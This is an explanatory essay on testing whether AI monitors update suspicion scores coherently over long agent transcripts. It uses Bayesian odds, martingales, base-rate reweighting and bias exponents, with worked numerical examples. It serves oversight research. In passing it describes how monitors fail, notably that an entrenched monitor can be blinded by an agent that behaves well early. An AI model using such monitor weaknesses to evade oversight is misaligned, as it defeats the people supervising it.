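# Testing whether AI monitors update their beliefs coherently over long interactions

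## How a monitor keeps a running suspicion score

An AI monitor is a model or classifier that reads another AI system's transcript and scores it for misconduct or harm. The transcript contains the messages the system received, the text it wrote, the commands it ran, their results, and sometimes its written reasoning. Some monitors read a transcript once, after the work is over. Others read it during the work and give a new score after each new piece. The part read so far is called a prefix, and the series of scores, one per prefix, is called a running suspicion score.

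Accuracy figures reveal little about how a running suspicion score changes along the way. A monitor may separate bad transcripts from good ones quite well by the end even if its score jumps at every odd command and then falls back, or creeps upwards only because the transcript is long. If the score is a probability, the expected value of its next change should be zero, given what the monitor has already read.

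### Why monitors read in pieces

A monitor keeps a running score mainly because an interaction can be too long to read at once. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents (language models that use tools and act over many steps) that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One classifier vetted the agents' commands and file changes before they took effect, and a separate offline monitor reviewed everything the team did. According to Anthropic, an earlier run by dozens of agents over 11 days produced about six billion output tokens, the word fragments that language models write. The larger team produced a third as many, or about two million per agent, not counting anything the agents read. *OwlSight* (2026), a monitor for models' written reasoning, takes at most 32,768 tokens at a time in its developers'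 evaluations. An average agent's output would fill that limit about sixty times.

The other reason is that a score produced after the run cannot stop it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concerns models that work on their own for hours, days or even weeks. The company built a monitor that follows the whole transcript as it grows and can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI argues that steps that each look acceptable can add up to an outcome nobody would approve.

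*PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses 1,000 paired ethical and unethical transcripts to test whether monitors can judge where an interaction is heading. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. In one example, an agent publishes university admissions criteria, revises the weights in the scoring rubric and discusses how applicants fit with particular faculty members. These steps are ordinary individually, but together they suggest that someone is deciding in advance whom to admit.

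### Three ways to produce the next score

The simplest design rereads the whole conversation after each turn and scores it from scratch. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used it on conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. After each turn, they gave the conversation so far to Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and recorded the probability it assigned to the answer "safe". Their alarm went off the first time this probability fell below a fixed threshold. One minus the probability is a running suspicion score. Earlier scores aren't used to compute later ones, but the classifier can still use any detail from earlier in the conversation.

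Rereading the transcript from the top each time takes far more computation than reading each chunk once. For a transcript of sixty chunks, it takes 1,830 chunk-readings instead of sixty. Storing the computations for text already processed avoids much of this work, but monitoring still takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. In that system, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass only possible concerns to automated investigators, which use more computation to examine the full sequence of activity.

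Rereading also requires the monitor to handle long inputs, which some cannot do. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) lengthened agent sessions from 2 to 64 turns. Two of the seven monitors tested were near-perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results did not predict this drop.

A second design carries forward the previous score or a summary of what came before, and reads it with only the new chunk. The guardrail in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) keeps a compact record of the session that tracks, among other things, how far the conversation has drifted, what the model has disclosed in total, and whether its refusals are weakening. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) uses a judge to assess the quality of transcripts, not their safety. The judge reads long transcripts in batches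 with a sliding memory, and the method tries to avoid splitting an action from the observation that followed it.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) compresses the history much further, into three variables with 60 possible combinations. One variable records the most sensitive kind of data the agent has touched, on a scale from none to credentials, so it can never fall. Twelve rules assign each combination one of five risk levels, and an agent that reaches the highest, "violated", stays there: "You cannot unleak data or unsend an email." This is a sensible record of exposure, but it is not a probability, so its changes need not average zero.

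When a monitor carries a summary forward, it loses whatever the summary leaves out. If an agent copies a customer file at step 12 and the summary leaves that out because it looked harmless, uploading the file at step 300 will look harmless too. Carrying the old score forward adds the risk of anchoring, where the new score stays too close to the old one.

The remaining design scores each chunk alone and combines the scores afterwards. *OwlSight* cuts long reasoning into windows that overlap by about 6,144 tokens and repeats the task description and scoring criteria in each one. *StopLoss* (2026), which predicts whether an agent will fail at its task, uses a single moving window that gives its monitor at most the last three steps, trimmed to fit 1,600 tokens, and a count of the steps so far. A warning sign from ten steps back affects the score only if the steps in the window still show traces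 of it.

A monitor can combine chunk scores by taking the highest or the mean. Taking the highest suits the idea that one bad act makes a bad transcript, but it produces many false alarms. If a scorer wrongly gives a high score to 2% of harmless chunks, and its mistakes are independent, about 70% of harmless sixty-chunk transcripts will contain at least one high score (1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70). Taking the mean can hide a single bad chunk, since one score of 0.95 among fifty-nine of 0.01 averages to less than 0.03. Either rule may be good enough for ranking transcripts, but neither gives the probability that a transcript is bad. To get that, the monitor needs a rule for how much each chunk should change its previous estimate.

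### Reading the score as a probability

Developers often ask for a probability. In a monitor prompt printed in *Back to Basics* (2026), the suspicion score runs from 0 to 100, where 0 means certainty that the agent did nothing to warrant suspicion and 100 means certainty that it did something unacceptable. According to the prompt, one way to understand the score is as "the probability that the agent behaved inappropriately". Dividing the score after chunk t by 100 gives a number between 0 and 1, written π_t.

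Other monitors arrive at a probability in different ways. The small trained monitor in *StopLoss* is scored by the probability it assigns to the answer "abort" relative to the alternative answers, rather than by a number it writes. The commercial models used as rival judges have to be prompted to state a probability. Annotators and models in *PreAct-Bench* can use a coarser scale of likelihood, from 0 ("certainly ethical") to 5 ("certainly unethical").

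Parts of the *Back to Basics* prompt don't fit the reading of the score as a probability. A score of 50 is supposed to mean that the monitor has no idea. But if one transcript in ten is bad, a monitor with no idea should report 10, because a transcript picked at random has a 10% chance of being bad. The prompt also asks the monitor to consider the malicious consequences an unauthorised act could have, which mixes how bad the act would be with how likely it is.

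Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, distinguishes confidence, a quantity the model outputs, from validity, which is whether an uncertainty statement has its stated meaning in practice. A prompt can make a monitor output a suspicion score, but testing whether that score is valid requires an account of how a real probability would change as the transcript grows.

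### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives that account. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that the transcript is bad divided by the probability that it is good. A probability of 0.10 is odds of 1 to 9. When a new chunk arrives:

odds after = odds before × P(new chunk | bad, prefix) / P(new chunk | good, prefix)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It divides the probability of the new chunk in a bad transcript by its probability in a good one, given the prefix. A ratio above 1 raises the suspicion score, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

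Take a monitor that starts with a suspicion of 0.10. The next chunk may contain a warning sign, say an attempt to read a password file, that appears in 80% of bad transcripts and 20% of good ones. If the sign appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, the odds go from 1/9 to 4/9, and the probability becomes 4/13, or 0.308. If it does not appear, the ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, the odds fall to 1/36, and the probability becomes 1/37, or 0.027. Counting through 1,000 transcripts gives the same answers:

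| | Bad | Good | All | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign appears | 80 | 180 | 260 | 0.308 |
| Sign does not appear | 20 | 720 | 740 | 0.027 |
| All transcripts | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 0.100 |

The figure of 0.308 is lower than many people expect after a sign that is four times as common in bad transcripts. It is this low because good transcripts are so much more numerous that they supply 180 of the 260 signs in the table.

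The monitor then applies the rule again, starting from the new score. Suppose the next chunk offers another chance for a sign, with the same rates and no connection to the earlier one. A second sign raises the score from 0.308 to 0.64, and its absence lowers the score back to 0.10.

The likelihood ratio has to be conditioned on the prefix because the second sign may only echo the first, as when a log entry repeats the same command. Given the first sign, such an echo would appear in good and bad transcripts alike, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the score should stay at 0.308. A monitor that scores each chunk alone and multiplies the likelihood ratios would count the same event twice and raise the score to 0.64. A monitor that carries forward only the old score has the same problem, since it can't tell from 0.308 which command produced that score.

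### The martingale property

Before the monitor reads the chunk, it does not know which way the score will go, but it can work out the average. The sign appears in 26% of all transcripts, so the expected next score is

0.26 × 0.308 + 0.74 × 0.027 = 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10,

which is the present score. The same holds one step later. At 0.308 the transcript is more likely to be bad, so the chance of a second sign has risen from 26% to about 38%, and 0.385 × 0.64 + 0.615 × 0.10 comes back to 0.308.

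A sequence is a martingale if the best forecast of its next value, given everything known now, is its present value. A suspicion score with this property is coherent. If the best forecast of the score after the next chunk is higher than the current score, there are already grounds for more suspicion, and the monitor should raise its score now.

The proof holds for any kind of evidence, however tangled. Let Y equal 1 if the transcript as a whole is bad and 0 if it is good, and let F_t stand for everything in the prefix after chunk t, which is close to the notation Xie uses for an interaction history. Because Y is either 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability that it is 1. So:

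π_t = E[Y | F_t]

E[π_{t+1} | F_t] = E[ E[Y | F_{t+1}] | F_t ] = E[Y | F_t] = π_t

The middle step of the second line is the law of iterated expectations. The average of a better-informed forecast, taken over what one might learn, equals the current forecast. In the table, reading the chunk sorts the 100 bad transcripts into groups of 80 and 20, but their total stays the same, so the overall share stays at 0.10.

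The law applies only if the later information includes the earlier. A monitor that rereads the whole prefix meets this condition, but one that sees only the last three steps loses old evidence as it gains new evidence, so this proof does not cover it. Y must also stay fixed throughout, and the averages must use the same probabilities as the score.

A coherent score can still move. In the example, it starts at 0.10, then falls by 0.073 in 74% of cases and rises by 0.208 in the other 26%. Falls are nearly three times as common as rises, but only about a third as large. When misconduct is rare and its signs are uncommon, a coherent score should drift down most of the time and occasionally jump up.

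The property is stricter for a whole batch of transcripts, because their average score should stay the same as the monitor reads, apart from chance variation. If the average is 0.10 before any reading, it should be about 0.10 for the same transcripts after ten chunks and again after fifty. Schirmer and colleagues list a limitation of their single fixed threshold, which is that the score at a given step may depend systematically on how far into the output that step comes. If that dependence makes the average rise or fall, the score is not a coherent probability.

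## When a suspicion score should have no predictable change

The average score over a batch of transcripts can rise or fall even when the monitor makes no mistake. This happens when the score refers to something other than a single fixed event, or when the test transcripts differ from the ones the monitor expects.

### One event, defined once

After each chunk, a monitor might report the chance that the transcript will contain misconduct by its end, the chance that it has contained any so far, or the severity of the latest step. Only the chance of misconduct by the end has to be a martingale. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) explains that the target of the forecast stays fixed and only the forecaster's information changes.

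With "misconduct so far", the target moves. Each new step is another opportunity for misconduct, and misconduct that has already happened stays in the record:

E[π_{t+1} | F_t] = P(misconduct by step t+1 | F_t) ≥ P(misconduct by step t | F_t) = π_t

On average, the score can only rise or stay level, but it can fall in a particular transcript, for instance when a later message shows that someone had authorised a strange command.

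A monitor's prompt may not make clear which event the monitor should assign a probability to. The prompt printed in *Back to Basics* refers to the probability that the agent "behaved inappropriately", and a monitor that has read half a transcript could reasonably take this to mean "so far". *PreAct-Bench* instead has monitors predict whether the steps shown will end in an unethical action. In a coherence test, the prompt should refer to the whole transcript, including the steps the monitor has not yet read.

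A running maximum also drifts upwards, even if the underlying score is coherent. In the earlier example, where suspicion starts at 0.10, the first chunk moves the score to 0.308 in 26% of transcripts and to 0.027 in the rest. The highest score so far is then 0.308 in 26% of transcripts and 0.10 in the other 74%, which averages 0.154. After the second chunk, the average maximum is 0.187. A dashboard that displays the highest score so far will therefore show suspicion rising in any large batch.

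This rule does not apply to severity ratings, because each rating concerns a different step. Regnier (2014), in *Efficient probability sequences*, draws the same distinction using forecasts for Hurricane Sandy in 2012. On 25 October, the US National Hurricane Center gave a 0.14 chance of winds above 34 knots in New York City during the 24 hours from the morning of 29 October. Its later forecasts for the same period were 0.31, 0.42, 0.80 and 0.92, and winds of that strength did occur. One can test these forecasts as a sequence because they all concern the same event. The centre's forecasts for "the day after tomorrow" went from 0.06 to 0.42 to below 0.01 on three successive days, but each concerned a different day, so the final drop was not an error.

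A severity rating may even return predictably to its usual level, since most agents go back to ordinary work after one alarming command. Foster and Stine discuss a similar series, in which each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus random noise. If the value is now 10, the best forecast of the next value is 8, and the best forecast of the value two periods from now is 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4. One period later, the series will be at 8 on average, so the forecast for the same date will average 0.8 × 8, which is still 6.4. The series changes predictably, but the forecast of its value on a fixed date does not, which makes the forecast a martingale. Foster and Stine write, "Most processes are not martingales – you have to make them". An auditor can make one from severity ratings by asking the monitor for the probability that at least one step in the whole transcript will reach a given severity.

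The score must also be on the probability scale. Some classifiers output log-odds instead. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update*, an analysis of a forecasting site, points out that log-odds are not a martingale. In the 0.10 example, a warning sign adds log 4 to the log-odds and its absence subtracts log 4. Since the sign is absent 74% of the time, the log-odds fall on average, even though the average probability stays at 0.10.

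### Steady decline on clean transcripts

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and each step has a 1% chance of being misconduct, whatever came before. The monitor recognises misconduct as soon as it happens. Before the first step, the chance of at least one bad step is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.395. After t clean steps, 50 − t remain, so

π_t = 1 − 0.99^(50−t)

| Clean steps read | Coherent score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.395 |
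| 10 | 0.331 |
| 25 | 0.222 |
| 40 | 0.096 |
| 50 | 0 |

On a clean transcript this score falls at every one of the 50 steps. Rare, large rises on other transcripts balance these falls, but an auditor who plotted only clean transcripts might report the falls as drift. At the first step the score has a 99% chance of falling by 0.006 and a 1% chance of rising by 0.605, so its expected change is zero. After 25 steps, 22.2% of transcripts have reached a score of 1 and the rest have a score of 0.222, so the average over all transcripts is still 0.395.

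A monitor whose score stayed at 0.395 until it saw misconduct would be incoherent, even though it would look steadier. Its average score after 25 steps would be 0.529, because some scores would jump to 1 and none would fall to offset them. In this example, the score should fall after clean steps because fewer opportunities for misconduct remain, not because the monitor has learned anything about the agent's character. If the monitor were also unsure how risky the agent was, clean steps would lower its estimate of the risk per step too, and the score would fall faster.

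Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use a similar example, in which a politician wins an election unless he makes a gaffe before polling day. Each day without a gaffe slightly raises his chance of winning. If the campaign is long and he makes no gaffe, an observer's estimate of that chance rises many times by tiny amounts, and a standard test of the average change would wrongly reject the observer's beliefs as irrational.

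The danger is greater for monitors because misconduct may be very rare. If the chance of misconduct per step is 0.01% instead of 1%, a hundred transcripts of 50 steps have a 61% chance of containing none. A coherent score would then fall at all 5,000 steps. The auditor needs enough transcripts with misconduct in the sample for the rises to appear, which usually means adding them deliberately.

### When the test set is half bad

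Adding bad transcripts creates a different problem, because the share of bad transcripts has to match the monitor's starting belief. The martingale property concerns averages under the monitor's own probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin include this condition in their definition of a Bayesian, whose starting belief must equal the true frequency of the event.

The share of bad transcripts in a test set often differs from the monitor's starting score. In PreAct-Bench, for instance, half the transcripts are bad. After one chunk, the monitor from the 0.10 example has an average score of 0.252 on bad transcripts (0.8 × 0.308 + 0.2 × 0.027) and 0.083 on good ones (0.2 × 0.308 + 0.8 × 0.027). The overall average is 0.10 if one transcript in ten is bad, but 0.167 if half are.

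The average has risen by two thirds even though the monitor updated perfectly. More chunks would raise it further, towards 0.5, as the monitor distinguished the two kinds of transcript more accurately. An auditor who overlooked the base rate would conclude that the monitor grows more suspicious the longer it reads.

Reweighting removes this effect. Each transcript gets a weight equal to the share of its kind that the monitor expects, divided by the share in the test set. For bad transcripts this is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and for good ones 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Five hundred bad transcripts then count as 100 and five hundred good ones as 900, and the weighted average is

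0.5 × 0.2 × 0.252 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.083 = 0.10.

The same weights apply to every change in the score, at every step.

To choose the weights, the auditor has to know the monitor's starting belief. The auditor can ask for a score before the monitor reads any of the transcript, or state the base rate in the prompt. A monitor told that half the transcripts are bad should start at 0.5, and the auditor should not need to reweight.

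The monitor's starting belief may be wrong for the setting where people use it. If only one transcript in a thousand is bad there, the average score of a monitor that starts at 0.10 will fall to about 0.083 after one chunk and keep falling. Auditors will see this fall if they weight transcripts by the real share of bad ones, but not if they use the monitor's own belief, which tests only the updating. An auditor should use the monitor's belief to check whether it misreads evidence, and the real share to check whether its scores can be trusted in use.

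Reweighting also needs labels, and it corrects only the proportion of good and bad transcripts. If the bad transcripts in the test set are staged attacks, they may contain more warning signs than real misconduct does. Their scores will then rise too much on average, however they are weighted.

### Transcripts that end early

An alarm that stops the agent also ends the transcript, which can make a coherent monitor look biased. Suppose the alarm goes off at any score above 0.3. In the 0.10 example, 26% of transcripts set it off after the first chunk. If the auditor discards these transcripts because they are incomplete, the score appears to fall from 0.10 to 0.027. If the auditor studies only these transcripts, the score appears to triple.

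The remedy is to keep every transcript and, when one stops, hold its score at the last value. The transcripts held at 0.308 and those at 0.027 still average 0.10 together. A martingale stopped at a time chosen only from past events is still a martingale, so stopping at an alarm doesn't bias the test unless transcripts are then selected by the result of the change being tested. Testing the second change only on transcripts that set off no alarm after the first chunk is valid, because their score is 0.027 and its expected value after the second chunk is also 0.027.

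Labelling the transcripts is harder. When the alarm stops an agent that was about to misbehave, the record contains no misconduct. If the auditor labels all these transcripts good, the measured misconduct rate among the 26% scored 0.308 drops to 0. The overall rate then falls from 0.10 to 0.02, which makes the monitor seem five times too suspicious. A monitor that prevents more misconduct will look worse on this test. The event should therefore be defined as "misconduct by the end if nobody intervenes". To find out whether it would have happened, developers can let a random sample of flagged agents continue in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where they can do no damage, or ask investigators to judge what the agent was about to do.

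Transcripts also differ in length for ordinary reasons. Suppose half of them last 10 steps and half last 50, with a 1% chance of misconduct at each step, and the monitor can't tell in advance which kind it is reading. After ten clean steps, its score should be about 0.165. If the transcript ends there, the score falls to 0. If there is an eleventh step, the score rises to about 0.33 before the monitor reads that step's contents, because the monitor now knows that the transcript has 40 more steps in which misconduct could occur. An auditor who compares scores before and after this point using only the long transcripts will find that they double. Including the short transcripts, whose final score is 0, brings the average change back to zero.

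PreAct-Bench leaves out the openly unethical steps, where a coherent score may rise most. In the 50-step example, if every bad transcript ended just before its bad step, the remaining scores would only fall. An auditor can restore the missing rise by adding the true label at the end of each transcript, as a final score of 1 or 0.

### Coherence, calibration and telling bad from good

A score with no predictable change can still be useless. A monitor that reports 0.10 for every transcript at every step is coherent, because its score never changes. If one transcript in ten is bad, the monitor is also calibrated, meaning that its stated probability matches the observed frequency. But its scores don't distinguish bad transcripts from good ones. Regnier makes the same point about a forecaster who always states the base rate, whose forecasts are reliable but add no information for anyone who already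 knows that rate.

Summary scores can make such a monitor look better than it is. PreAct-Bench rates monitors by F1, which combines the share of bad transcripts that a monitor catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct, a small language model, scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, which is the score a monitor gets by calling every transcript unethical when half of them are. Three classifiers trained specifically for safety averaged between 0.175 and 0.261, and human annotators averaged 0.907.

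A different monitor bases its score on only the latest chunk. The score is 0.308 if that chunk contains the warning sign and 0.027 if it does not. The table shows the monitor's expected results on 1,000 transcripts after two chunks.

| First chunk | Second chunk | Bad | Good | Share that is bad | Score from latest chunk only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Sign | 64 | 36 | 0.640 | 0.308 |
| Sign | No sign | 16 | 144 | 0.100 | 0.027 |
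| No sign | Sign | 16 | 144 | 0.100 | 0.308 |
| No sign | No sign | 4 | 576 | 0.007 | 0.027 |

This monitor is calibrated at each step. Of the 260 transcripts that score 0.308 after the second chunk, 80 are bad, which is 30.8%. Its average score also stays at 0.10, so checking the batch average would not reveal a problem. But the next change in a transcript's score is predictable. On average, a score of 0.308 falls to 0.135 and a score of 0.027 rises to 0.088. Monitors that read through a short moving window are at risk of this error.

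Regnier gives a numerical example of two forecasting systems that each make an early and a late forecast of the same event. At both times, the systems issue the same forecasts equally often, are equally well calibrated, and get the same accuracy scores, so tests that look at one step at a time can't distinguish them. But after an early forecast of 0.6, the late forecast averages 0.6 in the first system and 0.44 in the second. The second system is incoherent and wastes information. Combining its early and late forecasts lowers its average squared error from 0.160 to 0.149.

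This seems to conflict with *Beliefs Across Time*, a forecasting lecture by Denain and Steinhardt, which states that well-calibrated beliefs must be a martingale. Their simplest example is right. Someone who says every Monday that the chance of rain on Friday is 80%, and every Tuesday that it is 20%, cannot be calibrated on both days, because there is only one frequency of rain on Fridays. So if the average score changes between two times, the scores must be miscalibrated at one or both of them. The full martingale property requires scores to be calibrated given all the earlier scores as well as the current one. The forgetful monitor fails this stricter test, because only 10% of the transcripts whose scores went from 0.027 to 0.308 are bad.

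A monitor can also be coherent without being calibrated. Suppose one transcript in ten involves server maintenance, where agents read password files far more often than elsewhere. A monitor mistakes the signs of maintenance for signs of misconduct and updates on them perfectly. Its score is then the probability that the transcript involves maintenance. Whether it does is fixed from the start, so the score has no predictable change, and over a long transcript it settles near 0 or 1. If misconduct is no more common during maintenance than at other times, only 10% of the transcripts the monitor scores at 0.99 will contain misconduct.

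No test of the changes between chunks can find this error. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test has the same limit, since it will not reject someone who updates correctly from a mistaken idea of how the evidence arises. They note that adding the true outcome to the end of the sequence exposes many such cases. Here, that last step would move the score from 0.99 to an average of 0.10, which is a large and predictable drop.

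### What the scores alone can refute

The maintenance monitor's model is wrong, but its score does not drift. In other cases, a wrong model can cause drift even when the monitor follows Bayes' rule. Suppose a monitor believes that the warning sign appears in 20% of good transcripts, but the true figure where it now works is 40%. The sign then appears in 44% of all transcripts instead of the 26% the monitor expects. Each time the sign appears, the monitor raises its score to 0.308, as Bayes' rule requires given its beliefs, so its average score rises from 0.10 to 0.15.

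Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, examines how much predictable change in beliefs a wrong model can explain. In his set-up, many people share the same initial belief about a fixed fact. Each receives a separate piece of evidence and revises the belief by the same rule. An analyst sees the initial belief and the complete distribution of revised beliefs, without error, and knows how often each piece of evidence actually occurs, but not how often the people expected it to occur. The paper asks whether they could all have been following Bayes' rule.

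The answer is almost always yes. Molavi proves that the beliefs are consistent with Bayes' rule if and only if there is a constant c such that, for every event A,

average revised belief in A ≤ c × initial belief in A.

When there are only two possibilities, such as a good or a bad transcript, this rules out hardly anything. Someone who initially gives an event a probability of exactly 0 or 1 must keep that probability, but if the initial probability is anywhere in between, every pattern of revised beliefs passes.

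In Molavi's example, everyone starts by assigning an event a probability of 0.5. A quarter of them then move up to 0.8, and the rest become certain of it. Although nobody's belief falls, these changes fit Bayes' rule exactly if everyone had initially seen a 43.75% chance of receiving evidence that would have disproved the event, and nobody received it. The absence of that evidence mildly supports the event.

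By the same argument, a monitor can still be coherent if its suspicion score rises from 0.10 to 0.15 in every transcript. It only needs to have believed that the next chunk had a one-in-three chance of proving the agent innocent and taking the score to 0. Its expected score would then be 2/3 × 0.15 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.10.

Restoring the martingale property requires limiting what the monitor may believe about the evidence. Molavi shows that if those beliefs must be correct, the revised beliefs are consistent with Bayes' rule exactly when their average equals the initial belief. He also generalises an intermediate result by Shmaya and Yariv, which lets people be wrong about how often each piece of evidence occurs but doesn't let them expect evidence that never occurs. Under this weaker condition, a suspicion score that changes at all must sometimes rise and sometimes fall. The monitor whose score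 rises in every transcript would therefore fail, while the one that underestimates how common the warning sign is would pass, since its score goes to either 0.308 or 0.027.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a language model's current belief predicts its next change of belief. The paper cites Molavi for the statement that the martingale property is the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality. Molavi's theorem supports this only for reasoners whose beliefs about the evidence are correct. A predictable change may therefore come from bad reasoning, or from good reasoning with false expectations about what transcripts usually contain, and the scores alone don't show which.

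Both are faults for someone who relies on the monitor. Under Regnier's standard for a sequence of forecasts, no formula that uses only the forecasts so far should improve the latest one. Applying this standard doesn't require deciding whether the forecaster is rational. If scores of 0.308 reliably fall to 0.135, the monitor fails this standard, because its users can apply the correction themselves, whatever caused the error.

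The cause of the drift matters to developers who have to fix it, and they can find out more than Molavi's analyst can. Before the monitor reads the next chunk, they can ask it to estimate how likely a warning sign or a proof of innocence is, then compare those estimates with how often each occurs. If the estimates are badly wrong, better information about ordinary transcripts may be enough to remove the drift. If they are accurate and the score still drifts, the monitor is giving the wrong weight to the evidence or to its earlier belief.

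## Overreaction, underreaction, base-rate neglect and entrenchment

A monitor can give too much or too little weight to the new chunk, and too much or too little to what it believed before. Augenblick and Rabin describe all four errors by adding two exponents to Bayes' rule in odds form, an approach that goes back to the economist David Grether:

odds after = (odds before)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

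If both exponents are 1, this is Bayes' rule. A monitor with β above 1 overreacts, because it treats evidence as stronger than it is, and a monitor with β below 1 underreacts. If α is below 1, the monitor gives too little weight to its earlier belief, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. If α is above 1, its belief moves further in the direction it already leans. This is entrenchment, which Augenblick and Rabin call confirmation bias.

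Augenblick and Rabin treat the exponents α and β as dependent on the circumstances rather than as fixed traits, since the same person may infer too much from a small sample and too little from a large one.

### The errors after one chunk

In the example from earlier sections, suspicion starts at 0.10 and a warning sign appears in 80% of bad transcripts and 20% of good ones. The table changes one exponent at a time. Its last column assumes many more chunks follow, each with the same chance of a warning sign.

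| Error | Exponents | Score if sign appears | Score if not | Average after one chunk | Average after many chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | α = 1, β = 1 | 0.308 | 0.027 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| Overreaction | β = 2 | 0.640 | 0.007 | 0.172 | 0.10 |
| Underreaction | β = 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.053 | 0.086 | 0.10 |
| Base-rate neglect | α = 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.077 | 0.205 | about 0.27 |
| Entrenchment | α = 2 | 0.047 | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0 |

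The overreacting monitor exaggerates reassuring evidence as much as alarming evidence, yet its average score rises by more than two thirds because a score of 0.027 can hardly fall any further. Exaggerating the sign adds 0.332 to the score in 26% of transcripts, while exaggerating its absence subtracts only 0.020 in the other 74%. When misconduct is rare, overreaction therefore makes average suspicion drift upward, which an auditor could mistake for prejudice against the agent. If 90% of transcripts were bad, the same monitor's average would drift down, from 0.90 to 0.828.

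With a starting score of 0.5 and evidence as symmetric as in this example, the average score would stay at 0.5 under all four errors. An auditor who tells the monitor that half the test transcripts are bad doesn't have to reweight them, but then can't detect these errors from the average. The auditor would have to look separately at transcripts with high and low scores, where the scores drift in opposite directions.

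Overreaction and base-rate neglect both raise the average here, and underreaction and entrenchment both lower it, so the direction of the average also doesn't distinguish the two errors in each pair. Comparing how far a score moves with how much its uncertainty falls groups the errors into the same pairs.

### Overreaction is not base-rate neglect

Overreaction and base-rate neglect are easy to confuse because both give new evidence too much weight relative to the old belief. A chunk that carries no information distinguishes them. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so an overreacting monitor that starts at 0.10 stays there. A monitor with base-rate neglect (α = 0.5) takes the square root of its old odds and moves from 0.10 to 0.25. Two more uninformative chunks move it to 0.37 and then 0.43.

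An α below 1 discounts the base rate along with the evidence, so it pulls the score towards 0.5, where the odds are 1 and the exponent has no effect. By contrast, the monitor described earlier that scores only the latest chunk ignores old evidence but still uses the base rate of one bad transcript in ten, so its score returns towards 0.10.

Reversing the order of the evidence is a second way to tell them apart. Suppose one chunk contains the warning sign and another does not, and the two cancel. The score should end at 0.10 in either order, and it does so even if the monitor overreacts or underreacts. With α = 0.5, however, the score ends at 0.22 if the sign comes first and at 0.54 if it comes second. This test works only if neither chunk changes the meaning of the other. In many real transcripts, one does. For example, a command to delete a file means something different before and after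 the user asks for it.

### What happens over a long transcript

Taking logarithms turns the exponents into multipliers:

log-odds after = α × log-odds before + β × log(likelihood ratio)

If α = 1, every chunk keeps its full weight, and β only scales the total up or down. An overreacting monitor becomes too confident too early. After two warning signs in a row, its score is 0.97, although only 64% of such transcripts are bad. But the total still has the right sign, so the score settles near 0 or 1 on the correct side as evidence accumulates. Average suspicion therefore rises at first and later falls back. It is 0.172, 0.129, 0.141 and 0.120 after the first four chunks, and it tends to 0.10. An auditor who compared only the first and last scores of long transcripts could miss the error. Underreaction instead makes average suspicion dip early and recover slowly.

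With α below 1, the weight of each chunk shrinks every time the monitor reads another. At α = 0.5, a chunk read ten steps ago counts for about a thousandth of its original weight. The score stays between 0.06 and 0.94, no matter how many warning signs arrive or how long the agent behaves well. A single sign after a long clean stretch raises the score from 0.06 to 0.50, and the next two clean chunks lower it to 0.20 and then 0.11. Since one chunk in five contains a sign even in good transcripts, these jumps continue for as long as the monitor reads. Augenblick and Rabin, following earlier work by Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, show that the total movement of such beliefs grows without limit.

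Entrenchment is the most dangerous of the four for a monitor, because an agent that behaves well only at the beginning can make later evidence useless. At α = 2, a score that starts at 0.10 falls to 0.047, then 0.010, then less than 0.001, even if every chunk contains the warning sign. α = 2 is extreme, but the problem also occurs at α = 1.2. After three clean chunks, the old belief lowers the score by more than a new warning sign raises it, so no number of further signs of that strength can raise the score again.

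A monitor with α above 1 drifts even on empty chunks, but not every model of confirmation bias predicts this. Augenblick and Rabin point to one by Rabin and Schrag, in which a person sometimes misreads contrary evidence as support, so a belief does not drift when there is little evidence to misread.

Discounting old evidence can also be correct if what is being estimated changes. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) tracks whether a model's reasoning is currently reliable. When that can change between steps, its formula adjusts the old odds, sometimes shrinking them, before adding new evidence. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) describes language models themselves as discounting past evidence when they update. Some discounting makes sense for a monitor asked whether the agent is misbehaving at this moment, but it is an error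 when the question is about the transcript as a whole, because the event being estimated is fixed.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Using a single value of β assumes that the monitor misjudges all evidence to the same degree, which people don't do. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023) showed 500 people two decks of cards, one with more diamonds and the other with correspondingly more spades. A computer picked a deck at random, and each participant saw one card from it and stated the probability of each deck. Accurate answers raised the chance of a larger bonus. The evidence came in 16 strengths, ranging from cards whose suit pointed to the right deck about 50.5% of the time to cards whose suit did so about 95% of the time.

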